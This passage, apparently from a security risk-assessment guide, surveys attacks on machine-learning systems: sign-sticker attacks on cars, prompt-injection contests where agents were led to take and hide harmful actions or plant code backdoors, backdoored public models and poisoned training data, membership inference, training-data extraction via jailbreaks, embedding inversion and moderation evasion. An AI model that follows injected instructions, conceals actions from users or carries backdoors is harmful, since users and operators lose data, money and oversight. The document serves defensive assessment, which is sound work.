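With ten moments and a 90% chance at each, the hiding attack succeeds about 35% of the time and the appearing attack almost always. If the chance at each moment is 50%, the hiding attack succeeds about once in a thousand drives. Earlier studies averaged over moments or distances, so they would have reported 90% and 50% in these cases. The moments are not independent, since a sticker that works at 20 metres will probably work at 19. The success rate of hiding attacks therefore falls less than this calculation implies, but the drop can still be large. When Wang, Xie and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks to allow for memory, some with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

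A car's memory of signs can't explain which attacks on real cars worked. The car without this memory resisted every attack, and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. The researchers describe memory only as a possible major factor. The cars' hidden models probably also differed from the surrogate models in ways that only their makers can check.

The 6.67% average helps estimate how far today's published attacks threaten cars in general, but it is a poor estimate of the risk to any one maker, because each attack worked on either all three runs against a target or none. The maker of the one vulnerable car faces a hiding attack that fooled its stop-sign recognition every time and presumably works on other cars with the same software. An attacker could find this out in advance by renting the car, as the researchers did. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply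 to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they counted all the sales of five brands, and for four of those brands they tested only one model.

The harm depends on how the car uses the sign. The tests measured whether the sign appeared on the car's display. A driver watching the road can still see a stop sign with stickers on it, so a missing symbol may cause no harm. The danger is greater if the driver has come to rely on the display or if the car responds to signs by itself. An appearing attack could make such a car brake suddenly in traffic, leaving the driver little time to correct it. The researchers did not try appearing attacks on the four cars, so the 6.67% figure does not cover them. The memory that protects against hiding attacks also makes appearing attacks easier. The researchers drove at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park, so it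 is unclear how well the attacks would work in rain or at ordinary speeds.

### Agents that read outside content and can act

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send an email, change a file or make a payment. If it reads a web page or message that contains a prompt injection, the attacker may be able to make it use those tools for their own purposes. Because the agent's output is itself an action, it can cause harm without anyone having to believe it.

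The largest body of evidence comes from public competitions that Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. In the first, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025), people competed for \$171,800 in prizes by attacking agents that had simulated tools. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes the competition that followed.

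| | Competition reported in 2025 | Competition reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| What counted as success | The agent broke its operator's rules | The agent took a harmful action and, in most scenarios, hid this from the user |

About 3% of attempts succeeded in each contest. Agents may still have made progress between the two, because the later contest tested different models and defined success more strictly.

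In the first competition, harm meant leaking confidential information, adopting a harmful goal, producing prohibited content or taking a prohibited action. In one scenario, participants had to make a pharmacy's sales agent sell insulin at ten times the legal maximum price. In another, they had to make a shopping agent buy a gun for a 14-year-old. Attackers either chatted with the agent (direct attacks) or hid instructions in data that it read (indirect attacks). Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of user sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, at 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. Indirect attacks are also worse for users because their agents can go wrong without their having done anything to provoke it.

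The second competition used only indirect attacks. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so that the user would miss the deadline. In another, the attack had to make a coding agent insert a backdoor into a program instead of fixing a bug. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

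Those rates understate how often the agents did something harmful, because most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent also concealed the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 met the criteria in 23.7% of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. The published rates are appropriate where the user could undo the damage after noticing it. For irreversible harm, such as an irrevocable payment, the assessor should use the higher rates.

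Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to a single attempt, since participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Attackers who have to guess would probably succeed less often. But the rates average over many clumsy attempts, and a few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes, so a skilled attacker might do better than the average. The competition also excluded attacks that develop over several exchanges. Even with a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

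#### How far the attacks carried over

Both groups of researchers reran successful attacks on other models. In the 2025 contest, attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. Zou said in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks carry over between models.

Dziemian and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 successful attacks, and the share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL, a model with public weights. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws the same conclusion,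 but CAISI, a US government centre, helped analyse the data, so this isn't independent confirmation. The 2025 contest provides better support because most of its models were different.

An attacker who can't experiment on a company's hidden agent therefore gains the most by practicing on the most robust model they can query, and they don't need its weights. A test that prepares attacks only on a convenient public model could badly underestimate the risk to a strong target. These transfer rates may be somewhat inflated, since participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others. But many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the model those attacks had first beaten, so a failed rerun on a second model doesn't prove that it is immune.

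Attacks also carried over between tasks. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers of a separate 2026 contest, AgentBeats, found a similar pattern among 1,433 winning attacks. *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, their post on Lambda's company blog, reports that the same basic deception could get a false approval past an expenses agent and make a supply agent order 50 times too much stock. A company that discovers an attack on one of its agents should therefore test the others.

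#### Newer models and live systems

Gray Swan has kept repeating its contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and describes scenarios in which attackers try to cause irreversible harm, including stolen or deleted data, compromised systems and unintended payments. Some recent models resist the attacks much better. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), a news article, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates from a later set of Gray Swan tests, also within 15 attempts, ranging from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company's choice of model can thus change $s$ about fortyfold.

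Newer models do not reliably lower the rate, however. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect attacks, an automatic judge rated 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. The attacks also made agents worse at their intended tasks, so an injection that fails to steal anything may still harm availability.

A developer's own tests can show much lower attack success rates than outside tests. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI built to find weaknesses and to train its other models against them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of this attacker's direct injections. In the Gray Swan test, the success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0%, which implies an average of at least 1.3% per attempt, about 27 times as high. The difference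 between direct and indirect attacks may explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 Sol against its own attacking model.

GPT-Red also provides a rare test on a working business. OpenAI let it practise in a simulation of a vending machine that an AI agent ran in the company's office, then sent it against the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals: it cut one item's price to \$0.50, had an expensive new item listed at that price, and cancelled another customer's order. The practice in simulation carried over to the real system, as an outside attacker would hope. The losses were small because the agent controlled only snacks, but the same success rate against an agent that manages a company's purchasing would be far more serious.

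Checks outside the model can greatly reduce $r$. The Space Lab reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a web browser succeeded 3.70% of the time without extra safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them. The safeguards included checks on the content the model read and on risky actions before it took them. A true success rate of about 2% could still produce zero successes in 129 scenarios, and these are the developer's own results, but they illustrate how a company can limit the harm before it has a model that resists every injection. Injections can also harm privacy by making an agent reveal personal data.

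### Backdoors inherited from public models

In the fourth case, the attacker acts before the target model exists. They publish a model trained to behave normally unless its input contains a chosen pattern, called a trigger. A company then downloads the model and fine-tunes it. Nearly half of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues fine-tune other people's models. If the backdoor survives fine-tuning, anyone who knows the trigger can send it to the finished system and get the output the attacker chose. Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret doesn't prevent this, because the backdoor was already in the downloaded model.

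An attacker can also plant a backdoor without publishing a model. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), the *International AI Safety Report* warns that a few hundred malicious documents in the training data can be enough, and that defending against them takes far more work than planting them. This weakens an earlier objection to poisoning research, that it often assumed attackers could alter at least a tenth of the data. A few hundred documents are a tiny fraction of the web text used to train a language model, and the attacker needs no access to the developer's own files. The warning is about how easily someone can create a backdoor, not whether it survives when another company fine-tunes the model.

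Several things can stop an inherited backdoor from working. Fine-tuning may overwrite it, especially if the company retrains most of the network. The company may also replace the list of labels. If the trigger made the public model output "teapot" and the marketplace's classifier has no such label, the trigger may cause some other error or none. Cropping and compression can destroy a trigger in an image before it reaches the model. The attacker also usually can't choose who downloads the model, so this route suits an attacker who will accept any victim better than one targeting a particular bank.

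An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal a backdoor, because the model handles normal inputs correctly. The company also can't rely on a published defence to find every backdoor. Grosse and colleagues describe an arms race in which attackers repeatedly break new defences. But the company can test whether its own fine-tuning removes backdoors. It plants a harmless trigger in a copy of the public model, fine-tunes the copy as usual, and counts how often the trigger still works. If the trigger survives in 90% of trials, the company knows that its fine-tuning wouldn't remove a similar backdoor, though not whether the original download contained one.

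Because of that uncertainty, the formula for $H$ needs another factor, the probability that the starting model has a backdoor. Grosse and colleagues measured how often companies reuse models, not how often those models are compromised, so their survey gives no figure for this probability, and any single number would be a guess. It is more useful to assume the backdoor exists and ask what its trigger could make the system do. The trigger might get a banned item past a photo classifier and onto sale, or get any program that carries it past a malware scanner. If many companies had started from the same public model, one trigger might work against all of them at once.

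### What the comparison adds to a success rate

| Case | Attacker's access | Measured result | Action that follows | What can limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing detector | Sends messages, often without feedback | Detection fell by 3% to 10% | A message reaches its recipient | Other filters, a second login step |
| Traffic-sign recognition | Alters a sign; can rent the same car | 2 of 30 hiding combinations worked | The display omits a sign | The driver, and sometimes the car's memory |
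| Agent | Controls some of the content it reads | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts in the 2026 contest | The agent uses a tool | Limited permissions, review before risky actions |
| Inherited backdoor | Supplies the starting model or its data, then sends the trigger | Depends on survival through fine-tuning | Whatever the finished model controls | Retraining, changed labels, checks outside the model |

An assessor who ranked the cases by the third column could easily put them in the wrong order. One sticker fooled the car every time, but if 999 out of 1,000 drivers notice the stop sign anyway, 1,000 encounters lead to one car passing the sign. If nothing checks an agent's actions, 1,000 attacks with a success rate of 0.5% lead to five harmful actions. The agent causes more incidents even though its model fails 200 times less often.

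The ranking also depends on how much harm each incident causes, not just on the number of incidents. The one car might hit a child, while the agent's five payments might be small enough for the company to recover them all. If the agent could instead delete the company's only copy of its records, a single success might put the company out of business. The operator can often limit the harm faster than it can improve the model, for example by keeping a backup that the agent can't reach or by requiring a person to approve large payments. The assessor should then estimate $r$ and $L$ again, and check that the approver sees what the agent is actually about to do, since an attack hidden from the user may also be hidden from the approver.

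## Assessing privacy harm

In a privacy attack, the harm comes from what an outsider learns about somebody from a model's output, even if the model works exactly as its operator intended. Requiring a person to approve an agent's payments does not stop someone who only reads the model's answers. Many outsiders could try such an attack, since third parties could both send inputs and see outputs in 37.3% of the projects that Grosse and colleagues surveyed.

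In a privacy attack, the attacker usually transfers a method for interpreting a model's outputs, rather than an altered input such as a photo edited to fool a filter. To find out whether a hospital trained its model on a certain patient's record, an attacker can train similar models, learn how their outputs differ between records they were trained on and other records, and use that difference to interpret the hospital model's output for the patient. To read text that a company has stored as lists of numbers, an attacker can build a decoder using a public model and run it on the company's numbers.

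### Membership inference with shadow models

Membership inference reveals only whether a given record was in the training data, but that alone can be sensitive. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that a patient whose record was used to train a model for a certain disease probably has that disease.

Their attack relies on shadow models, which are surrogates that the attacker trains in order to study membership. The target is a classifier that returns a probability for every class. The attack has five steps:

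1. The attacker collects records that resemble the target's training data.
2. They train several shadow models on different samples of these records, if possible with the same algorithm or commercial service as the target. They know which records went into each model.
3. They query each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of other records, and label the answers "in" or "out".
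4. For each class, they train an attack model to tell the "in" answers from the "out" answers.
5. They send the target the record they are interested in, then give its answer and the record's true class to the attack model.

The attack works because models often behave differently on records they were trained on, for example by giving more confident answers. The difference tends to be larger if the model has overfitted, meaning it does much better on training data than on new data. Similar models trained on similar data show similar differences, so a rule learned on the shadow models also works on the target.

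An attacker who has no suitable records can make some up. Shokri and colleagues started with a random record, changed a few entries at a time, and kept the changes that made the target more confident of a chosen class. Against a model of shopping habits trained on Google's service, an attack using shadow models trained only on invented records was 90% accurate. But the search takes many queries, and the researchers warn that it may fail for complex inputs such as high-resolution photos. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a later attack that uses shadow data from other domains against models of networks of linked data.

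Shokri and colleagues tested their attack on a model that Google trained on 10,000 Texas hospital records to predict a patient's main procedure. They measured precision, the share of flagged records that were in the training data. Half of the records in each test were in the training data, so random guessing would have had a precision of 50%. The attack's precision was above 70% for half of the 100 procedures and above 85% for more than 20 of them. For the shopping data, median precision was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's in its default configuration.

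### A stricter measure of success

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) argues that average accuracy is a poor measure of privacy harm. It compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone.

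A real attack shows the same problem. It labels a record as a member of the training set if the target model has a low loss on it, and it was right about 60% of the time on a model trained on CIFAR-10 photos. But among the 1% of photos with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident, only 48% were members. The attack was good at recognising non-members but could not identify members with confidence.

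Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate, which is the share of members that the attack flags, at a very low false-positive rate, which is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. They also built a stronger attack, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). Some photos are so easy that any model is confident about them, whether or not it was trained on them. LiRA allows for this by judging each record separately. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the record and half without it, and notes each one's confidence $p$ in the correct label. They convert it to

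$$\varphi = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which roughly follows a bell curve, and fit one curve to the models trained with the record and another to the rest. The height of the first curve at the target's own $\varphi$, divided by the height of the second, is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose that $\varphi$ averages 4 for models trained with a certain record and 2 for models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If $\varphi$ is 4.5 for the target, the likelihood ratio is $e^{-0.125}/e^{-3.125} = e^{3}$, so this value is about 20 times as likely if the record was in the target's training data as if it was not.

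Carlini and colleagues reran earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 and scored them both ways:

| Attack | Accuracy when half the records are members | True-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss only | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models, Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Unusual records only, Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack by Long and colleagues has the lowest accuracy because it gives high-confidence predictions only for outliers, yet it exposes far more people than the two above it. LiRA also takes little computing against small models. Each CIFAR-10 model takes about six minutes to train, so training the 256 shadow models used for these figures takes roughly a day.

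Keeping the weights secret gives little protection. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) notes that black-box attacks are nearly as effective as white-box ones, because the strongest single sign of membership is the model's loss on the record, which an attacker can calculate from the returned probabilities. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) points out that LiRA assumes the attacker knows details such as the model's architecture, so keeping the training details secret may help more. The attacker doesn't need any of the target's training data, since LiRA worked just as well when the shadow models were trained on entirely different records.

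### How many flags are right

Suppose an insurer holds records on 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the training data of a model for one disease. The insurer uses an attack to identify these members, with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack flags 50 of the 1,000 members and 99 of the 99,000 others, so about one in three people flagged is a member.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the candidates are members, the true-positive rate is $T$ and the false-positive rate is $F$, then

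$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}.$$

If half the candidates had been members, 98% of the same attack's flags would have been right. Most published tests use this even split, so the precision they report can be far higher than an attacker would get on a real list of candidates. The hospital attack's precision would fall from 70% to about 2% if only 1% of candidates were members, and the precision of the attack on Google's shopping model would fall from 94% to about 14%. An attacker with a short list of likely members would get higher precision, so the assessor has to estimate $\pi$ for each attacker in the threat model.

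A precision of one in three can harm people when the dataset is medical. A flag raises the chance that a person on the insurer's list is in the data from 1% to 34%, which may be enough for the insurer to raise a premium or for an employer to choose another applicant. A blackmailer who can check names in some other way has to check 149 people instead of 100,000. The 99 people flagged by mistake may suffer too, although their records were never in the training data. If the model had learned from grocery purchases, even flags that were always correct would reveal little.

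The harm also depends on what the attacker already knew, because membership inference requires having the person's record. The Texas records listed each patient's diagnoses, so an attacker who held one would have learned little more about that patient's health by inferring that it was in the training data. The attack reveals most when the record is harmless in itself, such as a person's age, weight and blood pressure, and the training data covers only people with one disease.

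Shokri and colleagues distinguish between revealing that a person's record was in the training data and revealing a pattern that holds across a population. If a model links a visible trait to a disease, anyone can use that link to guess whether people who never gave their data have the disease. Removing one patient's record would not prevent this, so the assessor should not count it as a leak from the training data.

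### The dispute over large language models

Attackers can test texts in the same way, because a language model gives a probability for each next token (a word or part of a word), and these probabilities show how well it predicts a text. But good shadow models are much harder to build. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) mentions the difficulty of collecting data that match the enormous training sets, and training even one comparable model is expensive.

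*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks that need no shadow models of this kind on public models with up to 12 billion parameters. It reported the AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. On a mixture of all the sources, the best attack on the largest model reached 0.558. No attack exceeded 0.6 except on computer code.

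Duan and colleagues found two main reasons why it is hard to tell whether a language model was trained on a given text. Developers train these models on a vast amount of text and use most of it about once, so a single text leaves little trace. Texts also repeat one another. In the average Wikipedia text that the models had never seen, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data. The researchers also explained why some earlier attacks had seemed to work. The tests compared training texts with unseen texts written later, so an attack could succeed by telling old text from new.

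A failed membership test doesn't prove that a text's contents are safe. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in a text from the training data, the attacks classified it as a non-member with high confidence. If the text were a letter about someone's illness, the edited version could reveal just as much.

The weak results might have been due to weak attacks. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models for each target. The attack beat guessing, but under normal training conditions its AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. When they trained a smaller model for ten passes over the same data, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797.

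Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA flagged most strongly as training data for one model, 713 were in its training data. About half of all the texts in that test were. If only 1% had been, the same threshold would have given a precision of about 2%. Few attackers could afford even this attack, since they would first have to train 128 language models.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the trace of a single document more directly. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents, picked one from each pair at random, and repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, with the picked documents inserted. They then compared the result with the developer's released version, which was trained on the same data without the insertions. The comparison gave an AUC of 0.767 for documents that appeared once in training, but the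 basic attack caught 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The best version, which set a separate threshold for each type of document, caught 31.4%. If 1% of candidates were members, about 4% of the basic attack's flags and 24% of the best version's flags would be correct.

No real attacker would have that comparison model. However, Banaei and colleagues did almost as well with a model trained on the same data in a different order. An attacker might be able to reproduce such a model if the developer publishes the training recipe. Attacks without a comparison model performed close to chance.

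Membership is much easier to detect when the model has seen a document repeatedly or when the attacker can test a larger collection. For scientific papers, the attack caught most members at the same false-positive rate once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. A test on 13 matched pairs had an 80% chance of detecting that a model had trained on a collection, even when it had seen each document only once. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri et al., 2024) had already argued that the attacks work on language models only when the tester has many documents. A person who wrote dozens of forum posts may therefore be more exposed than someone who appears in a single document, provided the attacker can find similar posts that weren't in the training data.

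These studies mostly agree once we account for the attacker's resources. A text that appeared once in a large model's training data is hard to identify, even with a resource-intensive attack. This finding is much less reassuring for a hospital that fine-tunes a public model on a few thousand patient letters, with ten passes over the data. The hospital should test its own model, even if the original public model leaked very little.

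### Text that a model has memorised

Extraction is a more direct privacy attack because the attacker gets the training text itself. The attacker doesn't need to have the record already, but may need its opening words and does need a way to check that the output is real.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that existing methods could extract gigabytes of training data from public models. ChatGPT required a new method because its developer had trained it to answer like an assistant. The new prompts made it abandon that style and produce training data at 150 times its normal rate. This output included personally identifiable information, according to the survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024). The assistant training had made the memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it, so a test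 that uses only existing methods can miss a leak.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) scores four commercial models by roughly the share of a book that each reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. For the first Harry Potter book, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.8% and Grok 3 scored 70.3%, both without a jailbreak. With a jailbreak, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced some whole books almost word for word, scoring up to 95.8%. GPT-4.1 took many more attempts, then refused to continue, and scored 4.0%. The settings differed between models, so the scores can't be used to rank them.

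These scores can't be taken as the chance of extracting a patient's letter. A famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, in copies and quotations, while a letter may appear once. Hayes and colleagues tested ordinary web pages that the model had seen once. They correctly identified 713 of them as training data but couldn't extract any with a meaningful probability. An attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest one, which implies a chance of about one in 100,000 per attempt. Limiting the attacker to 100 queries would reduce the chance of extracting that page to about 0.1%.

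Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect that a text was in the training data and how easily they could extract it, so the assessor should test for both. A simple way to test extraction is to add invented patient records to the training data, some once and others four or sixteen times, and count how many a tester can extract from the finished model. This harms nobody and shows how much repetition the operator can tolerate.

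### Text recovered from stored embeddings

Many search tools use a model called an encoder to convert each document into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the tool can store them and search by meaning. A thief who copies a clinic's embeddings without the patient messages behind them can't read the numbers directly, but a decoder may be able to turn them back into text.

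Earlier attacks required many queries to the clinic's encoder, either to adjust a guess until its embedding matched the stolen one or to collect enough pairs of texts and embeddings to train a decoder. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) describes an attack that doesn't query the original encoder. The attacker takes a public encoder and adds an adapter, a small network that helps it imitate the original. The attacker then trains a decoder on this surrogate's embeddings and applies it to the stolen ones. The paper tests the attack on three encoders, including one that OpenAI sells as a service.

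*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a way to translate embeddings from one encoder's format to another's without a single text embedded by both. The method, vec2vec, first converts an embedding $u$ from the hidden encoder into a common format and then into the format of the attacker's encoder:

$$F_1(u) = B_2\big(T(A_1(u))\big),$$

where $A_1$ reads the hidden encoder's format, $T$ is a network that both directions share, and $B_2$ writes the attacker's format. A second function, $F_2$, translates in the opposite direction. During training, the method requires that a round trip return to its starting point, so that $F_2(F_1(u)) \approx u$. It also requires embeddings from the two encoders to look alike in the common format.

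A round trip can return the original message even when the translation is wrong. For example, $F_1$ could turn every message about a fever into one about an invoice, and $F_2$ could turn it back. The method therefore depends on both encoders arranging meanings in a similar way.

Limiting queries doesn't help once the embeddings have leaked, because neither attack queries the original encoder. A thief can also keep the embeddings until somebody publishes a better decoder. To estimate how much a leak would reveal, the clinic could write a few hundred invented messages, give a tester only their embeddings, and count the names, dates and diagnoses that the tester recovers. It should also compare the decoder's output for each message with a different message and count the matches, because in a diabetes clinic, a decoder that always produces the word "diabetes" would often be right without having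 recovered anything.

### Hidden instructions that disclose personal data

An assistant can also leak information that was never in its training data. If it reads someone's email or bank transactions while carrying out a task, a prompt injection in one of those items may make it send the rest to an attacker.

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei et al., 2025) tested prompt injection attacks on a fictitious banking agent. Across 16 tasks, the attacks succeeded about 20% of the time on average. Even when an attack otherwise worked, most models withheld highly sensitive data such as passwords, but they disclosed other personal data. They were more likely to disclose a password if the attacker asked for it together with one or two other personal details. The attacks also made the models 15% to 50% worse at their intended tasks. Some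 defences cut the attacks' success rate to zero.

The study shows that such leaks are possible in a simulated bank, but it doesn't establish how often an instruction prepared on an open model would work on a commercial assistant. The transfer rates that Dziemian and colleagues measured don't establish this for leaks either, because they cover many kinds of harmful action, and an assistant that resists unwanted payments may still disclose an address. The assessor should prepare the instructions on an open model, put invented personal data in the actual assistant's mailbox, send the assistant the instructions, and count the items that reach the tester.

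### Measuring the harm of a leak

Besides the success rate, the assessor should record how many people a leak would affect, how sensitive the information is, how certain the attacker can be that it is correct, and whether anyone can undo the leak.

| Attack | People affected | What determines certainty | What remains after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Members, and others flagged by mistake | Both error rates and the share of candidates who are members | Conclusions the attacker has already drawn |
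| Extraction | Anyone described in the extracted text | Whether the attacker can check that the model didn't invent it | Copies of the text |
| Embedding inversion | Anyone described in the stored documents | How accurately the decoder recovers names and details | The stolen embeddings, which better decoders may read later |
| Hidden instructions | Anyone whose data the assistant can read | Whether the assistant copied the data accurately | The data already sent |

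An attack can affect more people than just the users, because one user's mailbox can contain messages from hundreds of others who did not choose to use the assistant. For membership inference, the assessor should count members separately from people wrongly flagged as members, because a more accurate attack may harm more members but wrongly flag fewer people.

The sensitivity of information depends on who receives it as well as on what it is. A home address in a public directory may matter little to most people but a great deal to someone hiding from a violent former partner. The assessor should therefore note which groups could suffer most instead of giving each type of data a single grade.

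Uncertain information can also cause harm, but how certain an attacker needs to be depends on their purpose. A person suing a company for training on their letters needs strong evidence, while an employer may reject a job applicant on suspicion alone. For each attacker in the threat model, the assessor can compare the precision measured in the test with the lowest precision at which that attacker would act.

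The harm from some leaks can be reversed. A bank can replace 10,000 leaked passwords in a day, which ends the harm if nobody has used them. If ten patients' diagnoses leak, the hospital can retrain its model without their records, but any employers who have read the diagnoses will still know them. A single combined score could rank the password leak as worse simply because it involves more people, so the assessor should keep the four measures separate.

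## Assessing social harm

Social harm here means harm to people who neither run nor attack the system. They may see abusive or false content, lose trust in evidence they used to rely on, or suffer more of a model's errors than other people do. A violent image that gets past a content filter can harm thousands of people the attacker doesn't know, whereas a leaked diagnosis harms the patient it describes. Many of the people harmed won't know that a model was involved, so the operator can't rely on complaints to reveal the harm.

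### Unsafe images that a model accepts

On most large platforms, an automated moderator labels each post safe or unsafe before users see it, and staff may review the doubtful cases. Nie and colleagues (2026) also tested whether their transfer attack could get unsafe images past such a check. They altered images from UnsafeBench, a public collection for testing image safety classifiers, and asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether each image contained a named type of unsafe content (illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content). The attack counted as a success if the model judged an unsafe image to be safe.

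| Model | Unsafe images detected, unaltered | Unsafe images detected, altered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.7% | 1.0% |

Both models missed many unaltered images, so the attack did not cause all of the misses. But at least 88% of the images that GPT-5.5 detected in their original form went undetected after alteration. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figure was at least 98%.

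The models also gave innocent descriptions of the images they had accepted, describing violent scenes as people walking near a wall or as a decorated kitchen. If a platform's staff review only the images its model classifies with low confidence, they might never see these. A reviewer who read only the description would probably approve the image.

The researchers asked general-purpose models to judge images and did not test a platform's live moderation system. A platform may also compare uploads with known banned images, limit new accounts or act on users' reports. The rates are averages across four categories, so a platform that is concerned mainly about one category needs a separate figure. Nie and colleagues don't state how many images they used, so readers can't calculate an interval for the rates.

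An assessor can test a real system without exposing anyone to the content. The platform provides images it has already removed, the tester alters them, and together they run the altered images through a copy of the system that publishes nothing.

### From missed items to views

The share of rule-breaking items that a platform's filter misses matters because each missed item reaches an audience. Suppose users post 1,000 such items, and each one the filter misses gets 2,000 views. If the filter misses 5%, those 50 items receive 100,000 views. If attacks raise the share to 30%, 300 items receive 600,000 views. Exposure rises sixfold even though detection falls only from 95% to 70%.

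However, only some posters will use an attack. Let $n$ be the number of violating items, $v$ the average number of views of a missed item, and $a$ the share of items that posters have altered. If the filter misses a share $m_0$ of unaltered items and $m_1$ of altered ones, the total number of views is

$$R = n\,v\,\big[(1-a)\,m_0 + a\,m_1\big].$$

With $m_0$ at 5% and $m_1$ at 90%, close to the GPT-5.5 result, the totals are as follows.

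| Share of violating items that posters altered | Items missed | Views |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100,000 |
| 1% | About 59 | 117,000 |
| 10% | 135 | 270,000 |
| 29% | About 300 | About 600,000 |

An attack that almost always works therefore adds 17% to the harm if one poster in a hundred uses it. The sixfold rise would require posters to alter nearly a third of all violating items. The share could grow quickly if somebody built the attack into an app, so the assessor should calculate $R$ for several values of $a$.

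The average of 2,000 views can hide very different cases. One video with 500,000 views may do more or less damage than 250 posts with 2,000 views each, depending on what it shows and who watches. Similarly, 600,000 views might come from 600,000 people who each saw one item, or from 6,000 people who each saw a hundred. The assessor should report the number of people separately from the number of views, and note whether the viewers include children or the targets of the abuse.

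### Text that people can read and filters can't

People were getting abusive text past filters long before anyone tried to get past today's models with images. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) reported that Google's service gave very low toxicity scores to slightly altered abusive phrases, though their meaning was still clear. The service also gave high scores to harmless phrases.

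An outsider posting on a forum usually doesn't see the toxicity score a classifier gives their comment, so *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) used a transfer attack. A simple model learned which words counted as toxic from a public collection of comments that people had labelled for toxicity. The attack then disguised those words in new comments or added distracting words.

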